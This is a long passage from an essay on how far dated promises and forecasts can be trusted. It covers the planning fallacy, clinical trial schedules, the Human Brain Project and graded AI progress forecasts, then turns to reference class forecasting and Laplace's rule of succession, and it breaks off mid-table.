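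This is good evidence that people can be too optimistic without trying to win anything. The students may also have wanted to impress, since they gave their answers to a researcher. A comment in *Planning Fallacy*, a page on the forum LessWrong, cites an experiment in which anonymous predictions showed no such optimism.

### Scientists' forecasts of their own trials

Experienced medical researchers make the same planning error as students. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered trials how likely it was that the main result would favour the treatment, that the trial would recruit enough patients, and that it would finish by its registered date. The last column of the table shows the Brier score of someone who stated the usual success rate for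 trials.

| Event | Average forecast | Happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable main result | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finished on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators were much worse at predicting their own schedules than at predicting whether the treatment would work, although they had far more control over the schedule. Their date forecasts would have been more accurate if they had answered 50% every time. In a larger set of trials, 27% finished on time, but that set excluded trials still running.

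Investigators could not win a grant by giving an early date in a survey, so these results also favour honest misjudgement as the explanation. But only 17% of the investigators replied, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some may have felt obliged to sound confident about their own trials. Experienced colleagues already discount such numbers. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes "Muench's Third Law", by which one should divide the number of patients promised for a study by at least ten. Everyone interviewed for *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research* thought that investigators were generally too optimistic, and several said they tried to be pessimistic themselves.

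### Strategic understatement

Flyvbjerg has made the best-known case that cost forecasts are deliberately too low. In 2002 he and two colleagues examined 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters learned. But the planning fallacy also produces errors in one direction, and the students Buehler studied did not learn from their own late work. The pattern in the costs therefore fits both deliberate understatement and the planning fallacy.

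Testimony about private estimates is stronger evidence. In 1990 the planning scholar Martin Wachs reported interviews in which transport forecasters said their superiors had made them revise their numbers until they supported a favoured project. These accounts are direct evidence that some forecasts are dishonest, but they can't show how many.

Competition for funding can also produce early dates without dishonesty. Suppose five teams bid for a project that would take any of them ten years, and they honestly estimate 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 years. The average estimate is right, but a funder who chooses the team promising seven years will get the result three years late. The more bidders there are, the more optimistic the winner is likely to be, so the promises the public hears are probably less accurate than researchers' promises in general.

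### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the 1990s the sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises turn into requirements. In his account, researchers first promise that a technology will do something useful, and funders and companies that accept the promise set money aside for it. The researchers then have to deliver what they said was possible, while other people hire staff and make plans that depend on it. Rivals may join in case the promise comes true. In 2006 van Lente, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad outlined a field they called the sociology of expectations.

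By then, withdrawing is hard. A researcher who admits to doubts endangers colleagues' jobs, and a funder who stops paying has to explain why the first payment made sense. The people who decide may also never hear about the doubts. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie observed that scientists who do the work know its uncertainties well, while managers and users one step away from it tend to be more confident.

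This account explains why people keep supporting a doubtful promise, but it doesn't predict which promises will fail. The chip industry's roadmap also turned a shared expectation into a requirement, yet companies met its dates.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram's ten-year promise became a requirement in a similar way. Fitzgerald (2006), in *Mind over matter*, reports an earlier talk in which Markram conceded that an accurate simulation of the brain was more than a few years away. Boston University's copy of the article includes the remark that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime". Three years later he promised such a simulation within ten years. His team had by then simulated a small piece of rodent brain, which was real progress but hardly enough to justify the change.

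It is unclear whether Markram believed the new date. In the documentary *In Silico* (transcript from Film Platform, 2021), the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes him as having two personalities, a sober scientist and a "PR minded messiah", which suggests some calculation. But Markram also told the film-maker that the brain was "going to be built", and he had a personal reason to want it soon, because his son is autistic and he hoped a simulation would help explain the condition.

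His claims were not always so definite. According to the summary of Markram (2012), an article in Scientific American, digital brains "may" represent the workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain" by 2020. A single cell would have been enough to make the sentence true, but a reader could easily remember it as a claim about the whole brain. After the European Commission chose the project in 2013, Markram again spoke of simulating the human brain within a decade, which moved the implied date from 2019 to 2023.

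The project's ambition probably helped it win funding. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that it would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project eventually received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the European Union.

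In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and independent specialists called for clearer goals. In February 2015 the board replaced the three-person committee with a larger one. The Commission kept funding the project, which put more of its effort into shared tools and data. The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain.

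*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the Commission, praises the project for producing a detailed digital atlas of the brain, computers modelled on neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data and run simulations. The project produced more than 3,000 publications and exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. Its researchers also began a trial with 356 patients to test whether personalised brain models can improve epilepsy surgery. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* reports that Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, said it had aimed to change how neuroscience is done and had succeeded.

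These are substantial results, and the review is fair to the scientists who produced them. But Pipa and colleagues give the project's specific objective as building a research infrastructure, and by that standard the lack of a simulated human brain doesn't count against it. The largest model that Scientific American describes is a map of one part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, roughly one for every 17,000 in a human brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said he saw only "bits of the brain". Nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if spent on ordinary grants, and that comparison matters more to a funder than whether the project produced anything useful.

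### What bold claims earn

O'Leary's remark concerns one project. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and about 3,200 to two American agencies, NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They measured what share of each application's words came from a list of 139 promotional words, such as "revolutionary" and "unprecedented". At the Danish foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for applications with the smallest share to 21% for those with the largest, after allowing for differences such as the applicants' publication records. The American applications, all from one university, showed a similar pattern.

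Peng and colleagues suggest that promotional words may help reviewers notice original ideas, because applications with more of these words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways. If the words worked this way, one would expect original proposals to do better, but originality, measured by those unusual combinations, had no significant link with funding at the Danish foundation. Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral ones, and a language model then rated most of the applications as less positive. No reviewers took part in that test, so it can't show that the words win grants.

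Funders may encourage promotional writing in proposals, since NIH's own calls for proposals have also become more promotional, according to Asian Scientist's *How Scientists Are ‘Hyping’ Their Research Proposals* (2024). Familiar wording might help as much as bold wording. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) describes a study in which proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH money and were more similar to work the agency had already funded. The study found no significant effect on success at NSF.

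Exaggeration seems to help less with press coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described. About 40% gave stronger advice than the paper did, 33% of those about correlations overstated the evidence for a cause, and 36% of those about animals or cells applied the results to people more than the paper did. News stories usually repeated the exaggeration. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a paper of the same title, repeated the study on releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows how many releases led to at least one news story.

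| Type of claim | 2011, exaggerated | 2011, not exaggerated | 2014–15, exaggerated | 2014–15, not exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 59% | 52% | 57% | 45% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 57% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| People inferred from animals or cells | 50% | 43% | 44% | 35% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and both teams report no clear evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage. But all six are in the same direction, and Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so a small advantage is more plausible than none. Caution didn't seem to reduce coverage much either. In the 2011 sample, releases that added a caveat to a causal claim got coverage 69% of the time, versus 51% without one, though few releases had caveats.

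Media attention may also favor overconfident people. In a study of political experts that Tetlock published in 2005, those the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that journalists prefer the simple, confident stories of people with one big idea to a list of qualifications. Fame could also cause overconfidence, and his experts mostly forecast events they did not control. Still, his result is a good reason not to treat a promiser's fame as evidence that the date is sound.

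### Whether early dates speed up the work

People who set ambitious dates often argue that a team given ten years will finish sooner than a team given twenty, even if both are late. Buehler and colleagues tested this on a small scale by giving students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline of either one or two weeks. Students with the shorter deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, and the others after 9.1.

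In the same experiment, some students first had to work out how their past experience applied to the exercise. They predicted that they would finish in 7.0 days, compared with 5.5 for students who had no such prompt. The two groups took about the same time, 7.0 and 6.8 days respectively. So, unlike a deadline, a more optimistic prediction did not change what people did. The students had to meet the deadline to get course credit, but nothing happened if they missed their own prediction. Many public promises are more like the prediction, because the promiser faces little penalty for being late.

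Optimism can even slow people down. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) links it with a tendency to leave most of the work to the end, and someone who thinks a task is short has less reason to start early.

The reply is much harder to test on large projects, because nobody assigns dates to them at random. Only 13% of trials finished on time, but this doesn't refute the reply, since those trials might have taken even longer with later dates. Apollo and the chip roadmap support it, but in both cases the people who set the dates also had the money and largely knew what they had to build. The students' deadline likewise changed when they did an hour's work, not how long the work took. A date helps less when a necessary step is still unknown. Markram could hurry his programmers, but critics in *In Silico* objected that the simulation also required data on how neurons connect to one another,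 and nobody had yet mapped those connections for even one neuron in the cortex.

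## Forecasts and company deadlines for artificial intelligence

People began naming dates for thinking machines in the 1950s, when they knew few of the steps needed to build them. In a 1958 article, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same period computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics thought valuable, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

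Simon and Newell were building such programs themselves, so these were promises as well as forecasts. In 1956 their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic. But mathematicians already knew those theorems, and an important new one would be much harder to prove. None of the four claims had come true by 1968. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, so that promise had a date error of 29 years. In 1965 Simon also wrongly predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years.

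In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third named a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates were still to come. This doesn't prove that the open predictions were wrong. But if people always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, a listener can learn very little from the date, even though anyone who makes that prediction twenty years before it arrives will be right.

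Since then the predicted dates have moved closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Forecasters have also started to ask about narrower outcomes, such as test scores and sales, which anyone can check within a few years.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group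 gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

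A forecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible, and one who gave it 8.6% gets 0.84, which is hardly better. The errors on the four questions may not be independent, because all four results came from language models improving faster than people expected. Anyone who misjudged that trend would have done badly on every question.

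The tournament's forecasters, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the specialists 600,000, which was 60 times the actual amount.

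The specialists in AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so it is doubtful that the AI specialists did better because they knew the subject. They may have just been more optimistic. Across all the questions in the specialists' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

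Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Gilbert found the same problem in Finley's tornado forecasts. The comparison pools the scored questions, so it doesn't show whether continuing the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

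The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. The medians probably did better than predicting no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

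People who did well on the tournament's first 38 questions were as worried about human extinction as people who did badly. Short-range accuracy therefore did not show whose views about the distant future deserve trust, as some had hoped it would.

### Forecasts for the next year or two

In a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results.

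| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

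These forecasts were much better than those in the tournament. Timing helped, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% at about the time of the survey. Anyone who had heard about that result was predicting a further rise of 16 points instead of 38.

The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen forecasters and found that many expected companies not to publish a high score, because it would draw attention to their models' usefulness for cyberattacks. These forecasters were predicting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and they were wrong about the companies.

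The respondents were an unusual group. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The people who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. As in the tournament, accuracy on near-term questions did not show who was right about the long term.

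In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, though it is easy to misread as a promise. Their median dates were somewhat later. They also included many figures that they could check.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario predicted that something would take 12 months and it took 16, the pace was 75%. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave a range of 70 to 90%.

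A pace of 75% means taking a third longer than planned. The dams in the Muskrat Falls report took 42% longer, a pace of about 70%, so AI progress fell behind this scenario by about as much as those dams fell behind their schedules. That is a good result for a forecast that most readers found extreme.

The exact figure depends heavily on the graders' choices. In February, 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories to count computing only once. Averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75% in February. They had also published a faulty graph of the length of coding tasks that AI would be able to complete. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected version. Some of the improvement in the August grading may be due to the removal of the older predictions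 about test scores, at least one of which had been much too high.

Some events in the scenario had not happened. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but the AI Futures Project acknowledged that there was no sign of this. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how many Americans would name AI as an important problem.

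The group has moved its dates in both directions. They became later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier again. They cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. If so, the speed-up of research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed things down.

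That figure is uncertain. In August, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind the scenario, and three months later a closely related measure was ahead of it. Research may well have accelerated that fast, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, the lead over the scenario would disappear.

The longest series of annual AI predictions is in the *State of AI Report*, a review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. The report counts 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 as correct, or 48%. Another 13 were partly right, and giving them half credit raises the rate to 57%.

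The forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict and leave the original wording unchanged. They also point out that they choose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so 48% may be better than it sounds, but this can't be checked because they don't give probabilities. The latest batch had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It scored 20% counting only full hits, the lowest of any batch on that measure, or 45% with half credit for partial hits.

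Up to the 2024 edition, counting half credit, predictions about products and companies scored 75% and those about research 63%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38% each. The last two groups had four predictions each, so the gap could be luck. Several predictions marked wrong came true later. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the US-China trade war. It marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

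### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, estimated the probability that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by the end of 2030. The median was 20.4% among the experts and 20.5% among the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

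AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can reach a point where the speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, proved in 88 hours that it can. Another model needed 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

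The agents built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine infinitely many harmless flows into one that blows up. Their construction needed an outside force on the fluid that was too irregular to meet the official conditions. OpenAI's proof uses a smooth force, which the conditions allow. Scientific American accepted that this solves the problem as written, but noted that many experts had imagined the problem without an outside force.

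AI has done what the panel was asked about, four years before the deadline, but the question is still open. Murphy and colleagues specified that it resolves as true only if the Clay Institute reports the solution. The institute's rules require it to wait at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication, and until mathematicians generally accept it. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, but the question depends only on the institute's verdict.

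This leads to some odd scores. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, read the rules and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score for that, although AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. He gave 40% for 2030. If the institute reports the solution by then, he scores 0.36 and the median panellist 0.63. If a slow committee delays the report until 2031, he scores 0.16 and the median panellist, who was more sceptical, gets a better score of 0.04.

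Even if we ignored the rules and counted the prediction as true, that would not show that the panel was badly calibrated. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and this could be one of them. To find out whether events that a panel puts at 20% actually happen 40% of the time, we would need about thirty such questions on unrelated topics.

A single event shifts the odds between two forecasters. Mayland thought a solution twice as likely as the typical panellist did. If we had considered both views equally credible beforehand, we should now consider his twice as credible as the panellist's, which raises the probability that his is right from one in two to two in three. This is a useful but small change for such a spectacular event.

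The timing adds some evidence. The solution came about a fifth of the way through the period from the survey to the end of 2030. If the risk were the same each month, a 20.4% chance for the whole period would imply this for the first fifth:

1 − (1 − 0.204)^0.2 = 0.045, or about 4.5%

Panellists who expected AI to keep improving would have assigned even less probability to such an early date. But those who had read the rules were forecasting the institute's announcement, which they knew could not come until later.

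Other forecasts about mathematics are more informative because they erred in the same direction. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a panel member who had been more optimistic than most, gave a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

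In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast of more than a thousand published AI researchers was that a problem of this kind would be solved in about 2054. The date error is minus 28 years, about as large as Simon and Newell's error about chess but in the opposite direction. As with the Delphi dates, an early arrival doesn't by itself refute a median, but few of the researchers can have expected a solution within two years. Simon and Newell's promise of an important new theorem has also come true, though nearly sixty years late.

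### Developers' own dates

Leaders of AI companies have recently predicted what AI can do more accurately than independent forecasters, although they have an obvious reason to name early dates and the previous section gave plenty of grounds for discounting them. Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026 company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. His conclusion suits his own view, since he argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most tasks by 2030, but he also publishes the forecasts he got wrong.

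Work promised in six months that takes 18 is still a year late, and takes three times as long as planned. That delay matters a great deal to a customer who has hired staff for the promised month, though little to someone deciding whether to prepare for AI. The leaders' individual promises also vary more than this rule suggests.

| Who | Claim | Date named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met |
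| Demis Hassabis | A Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps | Around mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | A Tesla drives itself across the United States | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

OpenAI's promise is the hardest to judge because the company itself defined the terms. About six months before the deadline, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an interview that people should be able to delegate tasks to the intern "that would take a person a few days". Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the interview, described a system that would handle small research problems by itself. In September OpenAI still referred to tasks that take a person a few days, but it described them as "well-defined" and the work as "under human direction". These conditions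 make the test easier, although a human intern also works under direction.

The evidence doesn't quite match the promise either. OpenAI's figure for how often people had to step in covers tasks of four to eight hours, not a few days. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

The figure that drew most attention, 3.1, compared how long OpenAI's agents ran with how long people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked, but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end also adds a full day to the total. OpenAI itself warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, and that the number of experiments had risen partly because the company had more computing power.

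An outside judge might well have agreed that OpenAI had its intern, since agents in 2026 could do most of what the definition requires. OpenAI's next promise, an automated researcher by March 2028, will be harder to meet with a generous definition. Kahn describes it as a system that could choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. Choosing questions is the part of the work that researchers have handed over least, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote in 2026.

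Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. This was off by only a couple of months as a forecast about AI, far closer than the expert median, but it was less accurate as a promise about DeepMind's own work because a competitor solved one first. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, then gave the remark more weight than anything else in his forecast. Anyone who had dismissed it as salesmanship would have made a less accurate forecast.

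In March 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, which is clearly right if he meant all code written anywhere.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Programmers who direct and check an AI can produce far more code than before, so the AI's share rises even if they work as hard as ever. OpenAI likewise says of its own data that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret.

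Musk's dates for self-driving cars are the worst of the group. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla missed both deadlines, regardless of what its cars can do now. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a small number of cars with an employee in the passenger seat. The robotaxi service was five years late when it started and far smaller than promised.

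By then, a different company, Waymo, was running driverless taxis. It reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Murphy and colleagues used this figure to estimate that driverless cars made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

Musk also said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger marks both predictions as missed. Of the five claims it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. This 20% success rate is weak evidence about developers in general, because the sample is tiny and the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions. The verdict on Altman's claim also depends on what counts as joining the workforce, since programmers were using agents daily by the end of 2025.

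The promises that came closest to being kept were about software that a company could build and use itself. A self-driving car has to work on every street, a single error can do serious harm, and the company needs permission to run it. This pattern fits the record of other engineering programmes, but five promises from four sources are too few to establish it, and Musk may just be more optimistic than the others.

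### Test scores and use in the world

Developers may be better at predicting what AI can do than what people will do with it, and the AI Digest survey suggests the same may be true of forecasters. Its respondents were close on four of the five tests but greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

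Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Epoch AI now estimates that the figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the corrected figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been far too low.

The forecasters made the reverse mistake about public opinion and overestimated concern about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, which gives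 an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting every probability at 50%. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, before that forecast could be scored.

A test score can't go above 100%, so the difference in accuracy between the test forecasts and the revenue forecast is smaller than it looks. On Cybench, the respondents expected a gain of 27 points and the models gained 47, which is 1.7 times as much. Revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. Measured by these ratios, the worst test forecast was nearly as far off as the revenue forecast.

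Test scores were easier to predict for people who followed them closely and looked one year ahead, but other forecasts show that this has not been reliably true. In its first year, *AI 2027* was more accurate about revenue than about test scores. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best model scored 74.5%, but its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue was only slightly below the actual $20 billion, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and on the LEAP panel greatly underestimated test scores.

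Forecasters have underestimated revenue more consistently. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had already passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted that most things would happen sooner than they did, expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The one possible exception is Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high.

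The fivefold increase in customers' spending on AI suggests that they find it useful, contrary to the common view that AI improves on tests while doing little for anyone. But revenue from a few million enthusiastic users, or from other AI companies, can grow quickly without much change in the rest of the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They somewhat underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, expecting 4% when the actual figure was 5.7%.

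The panel's question about driverless taxis will be a better test of use in the physical world. The median expert expected them to make 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. Mayland forecast 2.2% and 17.3%, which match a yearly doubling from 0.27% in 2024. He thinks the experts paid too little attention to factories, permits and city-by-city expansion, and that a single serious accident could set growth back by a year. The 2027 figures will be the first chance to check whether forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics have overestimated the spread of driverless taxis.

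## How to put a probability on a new dated claim

Anyone who hears a new promise has to decide how far to rely on it before its date arrives. Six steps turn past records into a probability:

1. Rewrite the claim so that two strangers would agree on whether it had come true.
2. Choose two or three reference classes, because there is seldom a single right one.
3. Find the base rate in each class, counting the cases that never finished.
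4. Adjust for whatever sets the claim apart from those cases, such as unproven physics or unusually secure funding.
5. Spread the probability over the years, and leave some for "never".
6. Update when news arrives, and also when expected news doesn't.

### Reference class forecasting

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman, who helped to identify the planning fallacy, describes committing it himself. In the 1970s he was writing a school textbook with a team in Israel, and asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers centred on two years, and the team's curriculum expert also guessed about two. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

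Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice to start from past cases into a method for governments called reference class forecasting. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind, ranks them by how far they overran, and picks a margin that would have covered the overrun in whatever share of them the funder requires.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. It told planners to add 40% to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. That year, consultants applied these figures to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. They got a budget of £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. The promoters' total, including an allowance for surprises, was £320 million. Governments in Denmark and Hong Kong have also used the method.

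In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested reference class forecasting on real projects against two standard techniques, computer simulation and tracking a project's progress against its plan. It was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time. A smaller piece of evidence is that when Buehler prompted students to apply their past experience, their predictions were right on average. Both results come from fairly routine work with close precedents, where one would expect the method to do well.

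Government records are harder to interpret. A railway with 40% more money is less likely to exceed its budget even if the builders waste the extra, so a fall in overruns doesn't prove that forecasts have improved. Stronger evidence would be that about half of the projects given a budget with an "even chance" of being enough stayed within it.

### Events that have never happened

A base rate of zero is awkward. If none of four companies has kept a certain kind of promise, it would be rash to give the fifth no chance at all. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the 18th century. Suppose that before any trials we consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

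(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes so far, the chance of at least one in the next k trials is:

k / (n + k + 1)

Nobody has yet supplied a grid with fusion power. To estimate the chance that somebody will by the end of 2030, we can treat each calendar year as a trial. The years 2027 to 2030 give k = 4 future trials. We also have to decide which year counts as the first trial.

| First year counted | Failed years to 2026 | Laplace's rule | With a 1% chance in the first year |
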